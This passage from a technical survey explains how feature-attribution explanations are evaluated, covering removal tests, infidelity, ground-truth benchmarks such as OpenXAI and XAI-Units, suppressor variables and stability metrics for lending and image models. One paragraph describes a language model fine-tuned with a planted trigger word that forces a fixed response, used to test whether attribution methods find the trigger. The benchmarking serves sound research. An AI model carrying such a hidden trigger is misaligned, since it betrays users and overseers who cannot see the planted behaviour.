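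**Monotonicity** refers to several metrics. The AIX360 version starts from the baseline and adds the features with positive attributions, from least to most important, checking that the probability rises each time. This is a weak test for many models. In the lending rule, adding a job, guarantor or savings never lowers the score, so a check that the score never falls would pass any attribution, even a random one. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) uses the same name for a rank correlation between the attributions and the measured effects of individual features, which is much stricter. In *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for tabular data, an attribution does well if the features it ranks as more important improve the output more.

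**Infidelity**, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treats the attribution as a prediction and measures its error:

infidelity = average over I of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The terms are as follows:

- I is a change to the input, with one value per feature, which the tester draws from a chosen distribution. To remove only savings, I would contain the distance between the applicant's savings and the baseline, and zeros for everything else.
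- f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop in the score when the tester subtracts I from the input.
- I·φ is the drop that the attribution predicts. It multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results.
- The square makes overestimates and underestimates count equally and gives large errors extra weight. The average runs over many draws of I, and a perfect score is 0.

Unlike a correlation, infidelity takes the scale of an attribution into account. When savings are removed from the lending rule, I is (0, 0, 1). B predicts a drop of 1, but the actual drop is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The attribution (0, 0, 0.5) predicts the drop exactly. Both attributions get the same correlation score because one is a multiple of the other.

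The formula works only for attributions expressed per unit of each feature. Suppose savings of 2,000 euros contributed 0.10 to an applicant's estimated probability of repaying. Using 0.10 as φ would give a drop in probability of 2,000 × 0.10 = 200 when the savings are removed. The correct φ is 0.10 / 2,000 = 0.00005 per euro. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing per-unit attributions and total contributions separately.

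The distribution of I also determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. Sarpong and Commey note that, for any fixed distribution, this attribution is a least-squares fit to the model's responses. Yeh and colleagues prove that tiny changes to one feature at a time make the plain gradient optimal, while a particular weighting of random feature sets makes the Shapley value optimal once each result is multiplied by the input. An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

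A perfect faithfulness score covers only the changes that the tester tried. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-feature model with an output of 20, where removing the features individually lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of 0 if the test removes one feature at a time. But of the three attributions they compare, it has the worst comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency gap for its top two features. Those two features alone give an output of only 1, because most of the model's output comes from combinations of features.

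### The out-of-distribution objection

Each metric in these examples correctly measures something different, so a user can at least choose between them. A more serious problem, and the main objection to removal tests, is that removing features can create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. A drop in the score may then reflect the strange input rather than the loss of an important feature.

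Suppose a bank sets a 60-year-old applicant's age to zero but leaves "35 years in current job" unchanged. No such applicant exists, and the model wasn't trained to score one sensibly. If the score drops sharply, age may have been important, or the output may be arbitrary because the inputs contradict each other. Using the average age as the baseline helps only a little, since it might produce a 40-year-old who has held the same job since age five.

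Images have the same problem. Petsiuk and colleagues note that when pixels are restored to a plain background, an oval region may lead a classifier to predict a balloon with high confidence. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they use a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The constant colour removes more information than blurring but makes the image less natural.

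The distortion can affect some attribution methods more than others, because the test removes different pixels for each method. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently in their own attribution method, because slight changes in pixel values can cause large swings in a model's confidence. If an attribution's high values were scattered across the image, removing those pixels would leave a similar pattern of isolated specks. The attribution could then get the best deletion score because the specks disrupt the classifier's output, even if it picked the wrong pixels.

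A model's response to odd inputs is part of its behaviour, but the bank wants to explain how the model treated a real applicant. Tests that stay close to the original input, such as the first steps of a deletion curve or OpenXAI's small noise, are less open to this objection. However, the first steps of a deletion curve cover only part of the ranking, and small noise doesn't measure what happens when a feature is absent.

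### Four remedies and what they cost

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which scores an attribution by how much accuracy a model loses after retraining without the top-ranked features. The new model has trained on the altered inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it.

The most obvious drawback of retraining is the computing time. Comparing six attribution methods at five levels of removal takes 30 rounds of training, before any repeats. A more basic problem is that the retrained model is not the one the bank uses. If applicants with a steady job nearly always have a guarantor too, a model retrained without the job column can rely on the guarantor and lose almost no accuracy. The job would then look unimportant in ROAR, even if the original model had used nothing else. The new model can also learn from the shape of what was removed. If an attribution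 method removes bird-shaped regions from pictures of birds, the model can learn to identify birds by the shape of the hole.

ROAD ("remove and debias"), from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), uses noisy imputation to make removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It needs no retraining, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues report that it cuts computation by up to 99% compared with earlier methods. But it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, which is true in photographs but not in a table where neighbouring columns hold different quantities, such as age and debts. Large filled regions still look unnaturally smooth, and the classifier may recover the missing content of small ones from their surroundings, as Petsiuk and colleagues found with blurring.

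**Soft masking.** Zhao and Aletras (2023) developed a version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for language models that sets random parts of each word's internal vector to zero, in proportions that depend on the word's attribution, instead of deleting whole words. This avoids cutting sentences into fragments and uses the size of the attributions as well as their order. However, the tester must decide how to convert attributions into masking probabilities and needs access to the model's internal vectors, which rules out most models rented through an API. A partly erased word may also be unfamiliar to the model, so soft masking reduces the out-of-distribution problem without removing it.

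**Fine-tuning with random masks.** F-Fidelity (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) briefly fine-tunes the existing model on inputs with random parts masked, so that it learns to handle missing features. The masks do not come from any attribution method, which prevents the leak in ROAR. During the test, F-Fidelity removes only a random portion of the top-ranked features, to keep the amount of masking within the range used in fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model can be used for all the attribution methods in a comparison, so F-Fidelity needs much less compute than ROAR. But the tester needs the model's parameters and suitable training data, and the scores still describe a modified model. Fine-tuning might, for example, make it rely more on the guarantor whenever the job is missing.

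None of the four solves the problem of redundancy. An applicant with a guarantor and savings but no steady job is ordinary, so a model could handle such applications correctly and A would still have a comprehensiveness of 0. A low score on a removal test can therefore come from either unrealistic inputs or redundancy, and making the inputs more realistic addresses only the first.

The toolkits include few of these methods. Quantus has ROAD, but users who want retraining need a smaller project such as XAI-Bench. Quantus, OpenXAI, Captum and AIX360 all lack soft masking and F-Fidelity, so anyone who wants to use either method has to work from the researchers' own code.

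For tabular data, where ROAD is a poor fit, a bank could replace a feature with values from real applicants who are similar in other respects. This avoids implausible combinations, such as a 40-year-old with 35 years in the same job. But if the other features largely determine the missing one, the replacement will be close to the original value, and the score will barely change even if the model depends heavily on that feature.

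## Faithfulness tested against a known answer

Removal tests do not require anyone to know the right attribution. An alternative is to build a case where the right attribution is known in advance, and compare explanations with it. Researchers call this known answer a ground-truth explanation, and there are three common ways to build one:

- **Synthetic data.** The tester invents the features, chooses which of them determine the label, and trains a model on the result. The chosen features are the known answer.
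- **Hand-set weights.** The tester writes the model's parameters by hand instead of training them, and works out from the formula what each feature does.
- **Planted objects.** The tester pastes an object into a picture and trains a classifier to recognise it. The known answer is only a region, since nobody can say how much each pixel should contribute.

### Six ways to score agreement

OpenXAI has six metrics for comparing an attribution with a known answer. Suppose the known answer for a lending model is −0.6 for debts, +0.4 for savings, +0.3 for years in the current job and +0.1 for age. An attribution method returns −0.5 for debts, −0.2 for savings, +0.4 for years in the job and +0.1 for age. It has swapped savings and years in the job, and it has the wrong sign for savings. With k = 3, the scores are:

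| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top-k features that both lists have in common | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists and in the same position | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same position and sign | 1/3 = 0.33 |
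| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two full rankings | 0.80 |

Feature agreement is the most lenient of the four top-k scores, and it reaches 1 for any attribution once k includes every feature. Agarwal and colleagues therefore report the area under the curve over different values of k. They say they cover all possible values, but they seem to have stopped at about a quarter of the features. On HELOC, which has 23 features, random attributions would average about 0.52 over all values of k. The reported score is 0.149, close to the 0.152 expected if k runs only from 1 to 6. The same calculation roughly fits the scores on their other datasets.

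### When the model learns something else

Knowing which features determine the labels doesn't necessarily tell us which features a model uses. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this objection for graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and Agarwal and colleagues explain it with a table of four features, A, B, C and D. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model trained on this table may rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then get a low score, while one that wrongly names A and B would get a perfect score.

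Graph benchmarks are especially prone to this problem. A typical one plants a small "house", a square with a triangle on top, and labels each graph by whether it contains the house. A network might do just as well by learning to detect only the triangle. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists generating synthetic data among the common pitfalls in this field. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which presents the GraphXAI toolkit, adds that a model may be a weak predictor whose rationale differs from the planted one. It also warns that in some existing benchmarks a random node or edge is enough to recover the planted answer.

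OpenXAI's response is a data generator called SynthGauss, which works as follows:

1. It creates ten well-separated clusters of points with 20 features each. Within a cluster, the features are normally distributed and independent of each other.
2. For each cluster, it picks the influential features at random, with a 25% chance for each feature, and gives every feature a random weight between −1 and 1.
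3. It computes a probability for each point from the weighted sum of the influential features, and assigns the label 1 to points above the median probability.

For every point in a cluster, the known answer is the cluster's set of influential features. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the most accurate possible model must use these features. Because the features are independent, one cannot replace another, so a model that relied on other features could be made more accurate by using the influential ones.

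But the guarantee covers only the most accurate model, and *XAI-Units* points out that it may not hold for the imperfect models that training produces. On the synthetic data, OpenXAI's neural network is 90% accurate and its logistic regression model is 82% accurate.

Using independent features also removes much of the difficulty of real data. In a real loan dataset, income, savings and years in a job are correlated, and attribution methods disagree most about how to divide credit among correlated features. Users can set the generator to produce correlated features, but then they lose the guarantee.

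Even with independent features, a model has to identify a point's cluster to apply the right weights. It can do so only from the features that separate the clusters, which may not be among the influential ones. An attribution that compares the point with a distant baseline could reasonably credit those features, but OpenXAI would score this as a mistake against its known answer.

### Why SHAP scores 0.195 on HELOC

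None of OpenXAI's published agreement scores actually use these planted answers. Agarwal and colleagues report the six scores only for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and their appendix states that the ground truth is the model's coefficients. This avoids the objection from Faber and colleagues entirely, since the coefficients describe the model itself. It also means that OpenXAI can compute the scores on real data. These are the results for HELOC:

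| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.910 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.205 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.195 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The choice of ground truth largely decides the result, in which SHAP looks barely better than random, and worse on rank agreement. For a logistic regression model with output probability p, the gradient for feature i is p(1 − p) times its coefficient. That factor is the same for every feature, so the gradient always ranks the features exactly as the coefficients do. SmoothGrad averages such gradients, so it must get a perfect score too, and the coefficients of LIME's local linear model are a good estimate of the gradient.

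SHAP and gradient times input return contributions, which also depend on the applicant's own values. For example, a model might score applicants as 3·savings + 1·years in job, where both features run from 0 to 1. Savings have the larger coefficient, but for an applicant with 0.1 for savings and 0.9 for years in the job, the contributions relative to a baseline of zero are 0.3 and 0.9, so years in the job come first. Both rankings describe the model correctly. The coefficients are more useful for working out what extra savings would do, and the contributions are more useful for working out where this applicant's score came from.

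Integrated Gradients normally returns contributions too, but OpenXAI turns off the final multiplication, so the method returns average gradients. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zero, it would rank a logistic regression model's features exactly as gradient times input does. Its feature agreement on HELOC would then fall from 1.000 to 0.205, which is almost the entire gap between the best and worst methods.

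SHAP's score of 0.195 therefore shows, like its low score on PGI, that SHAP does not return coefficients, which it was never meant to do. It is not evidence that SHAP misrepresents the model. The sign agreement scores point the same way. Whenever SHAP shares a top feature with the coefficients, it nearly always has the right sign, while random attributions are wrong about half the time. (OpenXAI scales all features to between 0 and 1, so with a baseline of zero, a contribution has the same sign as its coefficient.)

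### Shapley values as the known answer

XAI-Bench (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021, *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*) uses feature contributions as the known answer. Its GT-Shapley metric is the correlation between an attribution and the trained model's true Shapley values. These values are very hard to compute on real data because they require the model's average output for every subset of known features. XAI-Bench generates data from known distributions, so it can compute these averages accurately even when features are correlated.

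Agarwal and colleagues call XAI-Bench's evaluation unreliable because its models may not follow the process that generated the labels. This criticism barely applies to GT-Shapley, because its known answer comes from the trained model.

Liu and colleagues tested a neural network on data where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. On GT-Shapley, which uses Shapley values as the known answer, SHAP scored 0.810, LIME 0.711 and random attributions 0.004. SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated features, scored highest, at 0.930. SHAP does well on this metric but badly when the known answer is a coefficient. Both results partly reflect what the methods were designed to compute, and Liu and colleagues recommend GT-Shapley specifically for comparing methods that try to approximate Shapley values. GT-Shapley is also slow to compute, because a model with 20 features has more than a million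 feature subsets.

Even the true Shapley values depend on how the tester fills in missing features. The tester can draw them from cases that resemble the input in its known features, or draw them independently of those features. The first method can credit a feature that the model never uses if it is correlated with one that the model does use. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend the second for explaining why a model refused a loan, and the first for learning about the data, such as which genes affect the response to a drug.

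They also found that scores on a removal-based faithfulness metric generally fell as features became more correlated. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when the correlation reached 0.99. The metric itself may cause some of this fall, because it replaces a removed feature with values predicted from the others, which barely changes the input when correlations are high.

### Models with hand-set weights

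*XAI-Units* pairs each synthetic tabular dataset with a small neural network whose hand-set weights isolate a single kind of behaviour. The known answer is usually the change in output when a feature is set to zero, so it is a contribution, as in XAI-Bench. The table gives the mean squared error of five methods, where lower is better. "Shapley sampling" and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.

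| Model behaviour | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| A value of zero is meaningful | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
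| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |

KernelSHAP has no error on the weighted sum, the same kind of simple model on which SHAP did so badly in OpenXAI. The plain gradient was not tested, but it would fail here because it returns the weights without multiplying them by the inputs.

The developers conclude that all the methods work well on the simplest model, but that gradient times input is unreliable on several others. They also conclude that methods that fit a linear model, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, do poorly when the behaviour is strongly non-linear. This explanation is probably incomplete for KernelSHAP, because with enough samples it converges on the same Shapley values as Shapley sampling. The gap between 0.470 and 0.055 therefore suggests that KernelSHAP had too few samples.

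Even with hand-set weights, the known answer depends partly on judgement. Suppose one feature adds 1 to the output and another cancels it, so the output is 0. *XAI-Units* removes the cancelling feature first, which gives a known answer of +1 and −1. Exact Shapley values average over both orders and give +0.5 and −0.5, so they count as partly wrong. The gradient methods do worse, returning 0 for both features because the cancellation flattens the gradient.

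When one feature sets another's weight, the order is reversed. In the developers' example, a credit model weights salary differently for old and young clients. The formula removes salary first, after which age makes no difference, so salary gets all the credit. The gradient methods return this answer, while Shapley values give age part of the credit and score lower as a result. If the developers had removed age first, age would have received some credit. As with the lending rule max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, knowing the model's formula does not determine how to divide the credit.

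The test for meaningful zeros has a similar problem. Its motivating example is a heart rate of zero, which matters to a medical prediction and should get a non-zero attribution. But the known answer is the difference between the output and what it would be if the feature were zero, so it is always zero for a feature that is already zero. The perfect scores in that row therefore do not show that a method can assign importance to a meaningful zero.

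The tests work well when the expected answer is less open to dispute. In one model, certain features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a baseline through the network's layers, had an error of 62.9 on this model. The developers found the cause in Captum's version of DeepLIFT, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. After they corrected this, the error fell to 0.000.

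The same benchmark includes a language model fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appears in the prompt. In the most aggressively trained version, removing one word at a time scored 1.000 for attributing the response to the trigger word. Shapley sampling scored 0.669, LIME 0.367 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. In the milder version, which kept more of its general abilities, no method scored above 0.08. Both versions learned the trigger through training, so the expected answer is less certain than for a hand-set model.

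### Localisation as a weaker known answer

For images, the known answer is usually just an outline or box around the object. Two common metrics use it:

- The pointing game checks whether the single pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the region. The score is the share of images where it does.
- Relevance mass is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region.

An attribution scores a hit in the pointing game if its highest-valued pixel falls on the object, even if 80% of its mass is elsewhere and its relevance mass is therefore only 0.2. Both scores also depend on the object's size. If the object fills half the image, random attributions will score about 0.5 on each metric, so results are hard to interpret without a random baseline.

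The bigger weakness is that the model may be using something outside the region, as with the butterfly on its leaf. *XAI-Units* demonstrates this by pasting shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds. In the balanced dataset, every object appears equally often on every background. In the unbalanced one, particular objects tend to appear on particular backgrounds, so the background helps identify the object. For convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, three attribution methods placed 94% to 96% of their mass on the object in the balanced dataset, but only 50% to 53% in the unbalanced one. The lower scores probably mean that the methods correctly picked up the model's reliance on the background.

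A vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image directly, gave scores of 68% to 71% even on the balanced dataset. The developers suggest that transformers have a weaker built-in tendency to focus on local details. Alternatively, the attribution methods may work less well on transformers. A localisation score cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody set these models' weights by hand.

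### Suppressor variables

A model can also make good use of a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature that improves the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

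Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features:

x1 = z + η

x2 = η

Here z is the signal to predict, and η is unrelated noise. In the medical example, x1 is blood pressure and x2 is the part of it due to age. The model x1 − x2 recovers z perfectly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient assigns both features equal importance, although x2 on its own is useless for predicting z. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the many other methods that assign importance to suppressors such as x2.

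Removal tests do not detect this. Deleting x2 leaves the model with z + η, so its average squared error rises from zero to the variance of η. The test therefore gives an attribution a higher score for assigning x2 a large value. OpenXAI's agreement scores would do the same, since they treat the coefficients 1 and −1 as the right answer. OpenXAI's synthetic data has no such suppressors within a cluster, because a suppressor has to be related to another feature and the features within a cluster are unrelated.

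Whether the attribution is wrong depends on its purpose. Changing a patient's age while keeping blood pressure fixed changes the model's output, so an attribution that credits age is faithful to the model. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that age predicts the disease. Haufe and colleagues argue that people use attributions mainly to draw conclusions of this kind, such as when they check a model against expert knowledge or look for new scientific associations. They propose that a method should credit only features that are statistically associated with the target, and call this the statistical association property.

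The distinction matters for audits. Suppose a hiring model gives a large weight to an applicant's sex. It may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another feature, such as a test score. The attribution looks the same in both cases. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about image classifiers, which may use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer or may only be correcting for the way it alters the picture. In the experiments, models trained on data where the watermark carried no information did equally well on images without it, so correcting for a watermark can be harmless.

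One remedy, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the two-feature example, the output is z and x2 is pure noise, so Pattern gives x2 a value of zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the approach beyond linear models.

But checking features one at a time can also miss important ones. Suppose the target is whether two coin tosses match. The two tosses together determine the answer, but neither gives any information about it alone. If the statistical association property were applied to each toss separately, neither could receive credit, and Pattern would assign zero to both. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a similar example and concludes that importance measures must consider features jointly, and use knowledge of how the features cause one another, to distinguish such interactions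 from suppression.

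## Stability under small changes to the input

To compute a stability metric, the tester changes the input slightly, runs the attribution method again and compares the two results. This requires neither a known answer nor a baseline value. Suppose two loan applicants differ only by a few euros of savings, and the bank's model gives both a 0.45 probability of repaying. If the bank tells one that debts were the main reason and the other that it was a short time in the job, both have reason to doubt the explanation.

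### Measuring the change in an explanation

In the formulas below, φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and x′ is a slightly altered version of x. The double bars stand for the size of a difference, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

**The local Lipschitz estimate** comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

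local Lipschitz estimate = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst x′ with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose where to look next. They allowed 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. For categorical features, where a tiny change has no meaning, they compared each record with real records close to it. No particular score counts as good, so they used the metric only to compare methods. In one test, they slightly altered a photograph of a bull mastiff. The classifier's probabilities for the two versions were 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps looked very different.

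**Max-sensitivity**, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

max-sensitivity = max over x′ within distance r of x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

**Average sensitivity** replaces the maximum with an average over the altered inputs. Bhatt and colleagues define both the maximum and the average over nearby dataset points with the same model output. Pereira and colleagues argue that the maximum still matters in high-stakes settings, because an acceptable average can hide one very large change.

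Most software estimates these scores by random sampling:

1. Compute the attribution for the original input.
2. Draw random perturbations from a small neighbourhood. Captum by default changes each feature by no more than a fixed radius.
3. Compute the attribution for each altered input, using the same method and settings.
4. Measure how far each new attribution is from the original, and take the maximum or the average.

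Tools vary widely in how many perturbed inputs they sample by default. Quantus samples 200 for max-sensitivity, while tint, a library for time series, samples 10 for its Lipschitz metric.

The lending rule max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3 shows why Yeh and colleagues dropped the division. Suppose the job and the guarantor can vary in strength, and an applicant has a job of 1.00, a guarantor of 0.99 and savings of 1. The gradient is (1, 0, 0.5), because the job is slightly stronger. If the guarantor rises to 1.01, the gradient becomes (0, 1, 0.5). The explanation moves by 1.41 and the input by 0.02, a ratio of about 71, although the score only rises from 1.50 to 1.51. If the guarantor instead rises from 0.999 to 1.001, the ratio is about 707. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs get closer, while max-sensitivity stays at about 1.41.

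In the same example, SHAP attributions with a baseline of zero barely change, going from (0.505, 0.495, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.51, 0.5), a ratio of about 0.8. Two methods can therefore differ greatly in stability on the same model and applicant.

### Relative stability: RIS, RRS and ROS

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed the three relative metrics that OpenXAI uses. All three have the same numerator, the proportional change in the explanation:

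E = ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖

The division inside the bars is done feature by feature. Proportional changes make it possible to compare methods whose attributions have very different sizes. The denominators differ:

Relative Input Stability (RIS) = max over x′ of E / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

Relative Representation Stability (RRS) = max over x′ of E / ‖(L(x) − L(x′)) / L(x)‖

Relative Output Stability (ROS) = max over x′ of E / ‖(f(x) − f(x′)) / f(x)‖

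L(x) is the model's internal representation of the input, such as the values in a hidden layer, and f(x) is the predicted probability. The denominator has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero. Lower scores are better for all three metrics, despite the word "stability" in their names.

This is OpenXAI's version of ROS. The original uses the absolute change in the logit, the model's score before conversion to a probability.

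Dividing by the change in the input allows the explanation to change more when the input changes more. But a model can represent similar inputs differently. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points, then perturbed some of the points slightly. The predicted class stayed the same, but the internal representations of some perturbed points moved close to those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, so RRS divides by the change in the representation. ROS divides by the change in the output instead, for users who can see only the outputs.

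Suppose a perturbation changes an explanation by 10%, the input by 1%, the internal representation by 5% and the output by 0.1%. If this is the worst perturbation for each metric, the scores are:

- RIS = 10 / 1 = 10
- RRS = 10 / 5 = 2
- ROS = 10 / 0.1 = 100

The explanation changed by the same amount in all three cases. The ROS of 100 means that its proportional change was 100 times the output's, which may or may not be a problem for the person reading the explanation.

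All three metrics use only perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged. An attribution for a classifier usually explains the score of the predicted class, so if a perturbation turns "approve" into "reject", the two attributions explain different scores and need not match. By default, the RIS metric in Quantus returns "not a number" when the prediction changes.

Requiring the predicted class to stay the same is a crude check that the model's behaviour has not changed. With a cut-off of 0.5, a probability that rises from 0.51 to 0.90 passes, while one that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 fails. The check therefore discards the most comparisons for applicants close to the cut-off, who may care most about the reasons. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) adapts RIS to explanations of a model's uncertainty, which has no classes, by requiring the two uncertainty estimates to be within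 0.05 of each other. A similar tolerance on the predicted probability would suit lending models.

### Small denominators and missed maxima

A relative score can be high because the explanation changed a lot or because the denominator was tiny. If the output in the example had changed by 0.001% instead of 0.1%, ROS would have been 10,000. Changes this small can easily occur when a classifier's probability has levelled off near 1. The score is limited only by the minimum value set for the denominator. With a minimum of one millionth, the Quantus default for RIS, a 10% change in the explanation can produce a score of 100,000.

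The numerator also divides by numbers that can be small, because it divides each feature's change in attribution by its original attribution. If the attribution for debts goes from 0.30 to 0.31, that is a change of about 3%, but if the attribution for an irrelevant feature goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, that is a change of 9,900%, which dominates the score even though no applicant would notice the change.

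Features with a value of zero cause a similar problem in RIS. Agarwal and colleagues convert the 20 features of German Credit into 60 columns by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. At least 40 of the 60 columns are therefore zero for any applicant, and the RIS formula is undefined for those columns unless the software adjusts for the zeros.

Scores from different relative metrics are not comparable either. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues found that the median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS for every attribution method they tested, which they put down to the influence of input differences on RIS. The lower RIS scores do not mean that the explanations were more stable.

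Random sampling causes the opposite error, because the largest value in a sample can never exceed the true maximum. A method can therefore look stable because the tester tried too few perturbations. If one perturbation in a thousand causes a drastic change, 200 random draws have an 18% chance of including at least one, and 10 draws have a 1% chance.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, measured how large this error can be. They replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which works roughly like selective breeding. It starts with 1,000 slightly altered images, favours those whose explanations have changed most while the classification has stayed correct, mixes their pixels, adds random changes and repeats this for 500 rounds. The algorithm needs only the inputs and outputs of the model and the attribution method, so it also works for LIME and SHAP. With 500,000 samples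 for each approach, the average max-sensitivity over 100 images was:

| Dataset | Random sampling | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15.2 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 38.5 | 328.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 11.3 | 192.2 |

The search optimised a related measure of the difference between explanations, rather than max-sensitivity itself, so the true maxima could be higher than those it found. Random sampling missed most of the instability on faces even with 500,000 draws, and Quantus uses 200 draws by default.

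### What OpenXAI found

Agarwal and colleagues tested all six attribution methods and random attributions on the first 1,000 test instances of each dataset, and reported average scores on a log scale. German Credit has only 1,000 records including the training data, so its results must come from fewer instances, probably about 300 given OpenXAI's usual 70/30 split. These are the results for logistic regression, where lower is better:

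| Method | RIS (log) | ROS (log) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.78 | −1.20 |
| Gradient | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Gradient times input | 0.47 | 3.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.87 | 10.71 |
| LIME | 9.59 | 11.34 |
| SHAP | 10.01 | 13.88 |
| Random | 12.84 | 14.78 |

The table has no RRS column because RRS is equivalent to ROS for logistic regression. A log score of 0 means the explanation and the input changed by the same proportion. If the logs are natural, Integrated Gradients explanations changed about half as much as the input, and LIME explanations about 15,000 times as much. Integrated Gradients also did best on average across all datasets, with 1.95 for RIS and 1.86 for ROS, while LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and random attributions scored between roughly 10 and 15.

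The gap is suspiciously large. The three methods with good scores always return the same attribution for the same input, while the other four normally draw random numbers on each run. Suppose LIME's attribution for debts varies by 5% between runs. If the tester changes the input by 0.001%, this variation alone gives a ratio of 5,000, even if LIME is not sensitive to the input.

SmoothGrad is the best evidence for this explanation. Its averaging should make it steadier than the plain gradient. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's attributions can change, which tightens as the noise increases. But the proof applies to the exact average, while a program averages a finite number of noisy copies. On German Credit, the plain gradient had a log RIS of −0.01 and SmoothGrad had 8.87. It is hard to see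 what besides this finite sampling could explain the gap on such a smooth model.

In earlier experiments by Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the most *stable* method on RRS and ROS, beating the others by 12.7% on average. They used 100 test points per dataset and 50 perturbations per point. The OpenXAI paper says that its results hold for its chosen settings, and changing the number of noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages could plausibly reverse the ranking. Before concluding that LIME or SmoothGrad is unstable, a user should run it twice on the same input to see how much the explanations differ even when the input doesn't change.

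### The constant explanation

A bank could get a perfect stability score by sending every applicant the same explanation, because the numerator of every metric in this section is zero when φ(x) never changes. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation scores best on max-sensitivity, even though it may be nonsensical. For the same reason, *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) warns against using sensitivity alone.

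Giving every applicant the same explanation can be correct. For logistic regression, a method that always returned the model's coefficients would get perfect scores for both stability and OpenXAI's agreement metrics. For a neural network that weighs features differently for different applicants, a single explanation for everyone would still be perfectly stable, but it would be useless. Evaluations therefore need to report faithfulness alongside stability.

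Stability and faithfulness do not have to conflict. Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's averaging to several attribution methods and found that a moderate amount usually improved both. For the plain gradient on MNIST, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 (lower is better for both). But on ImageNet, the method with the lowest infidelity (0.04) also had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33), so choosing by stability alone would have ruled out the most faithful method.

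### Should an explanation be stable where the model is not?

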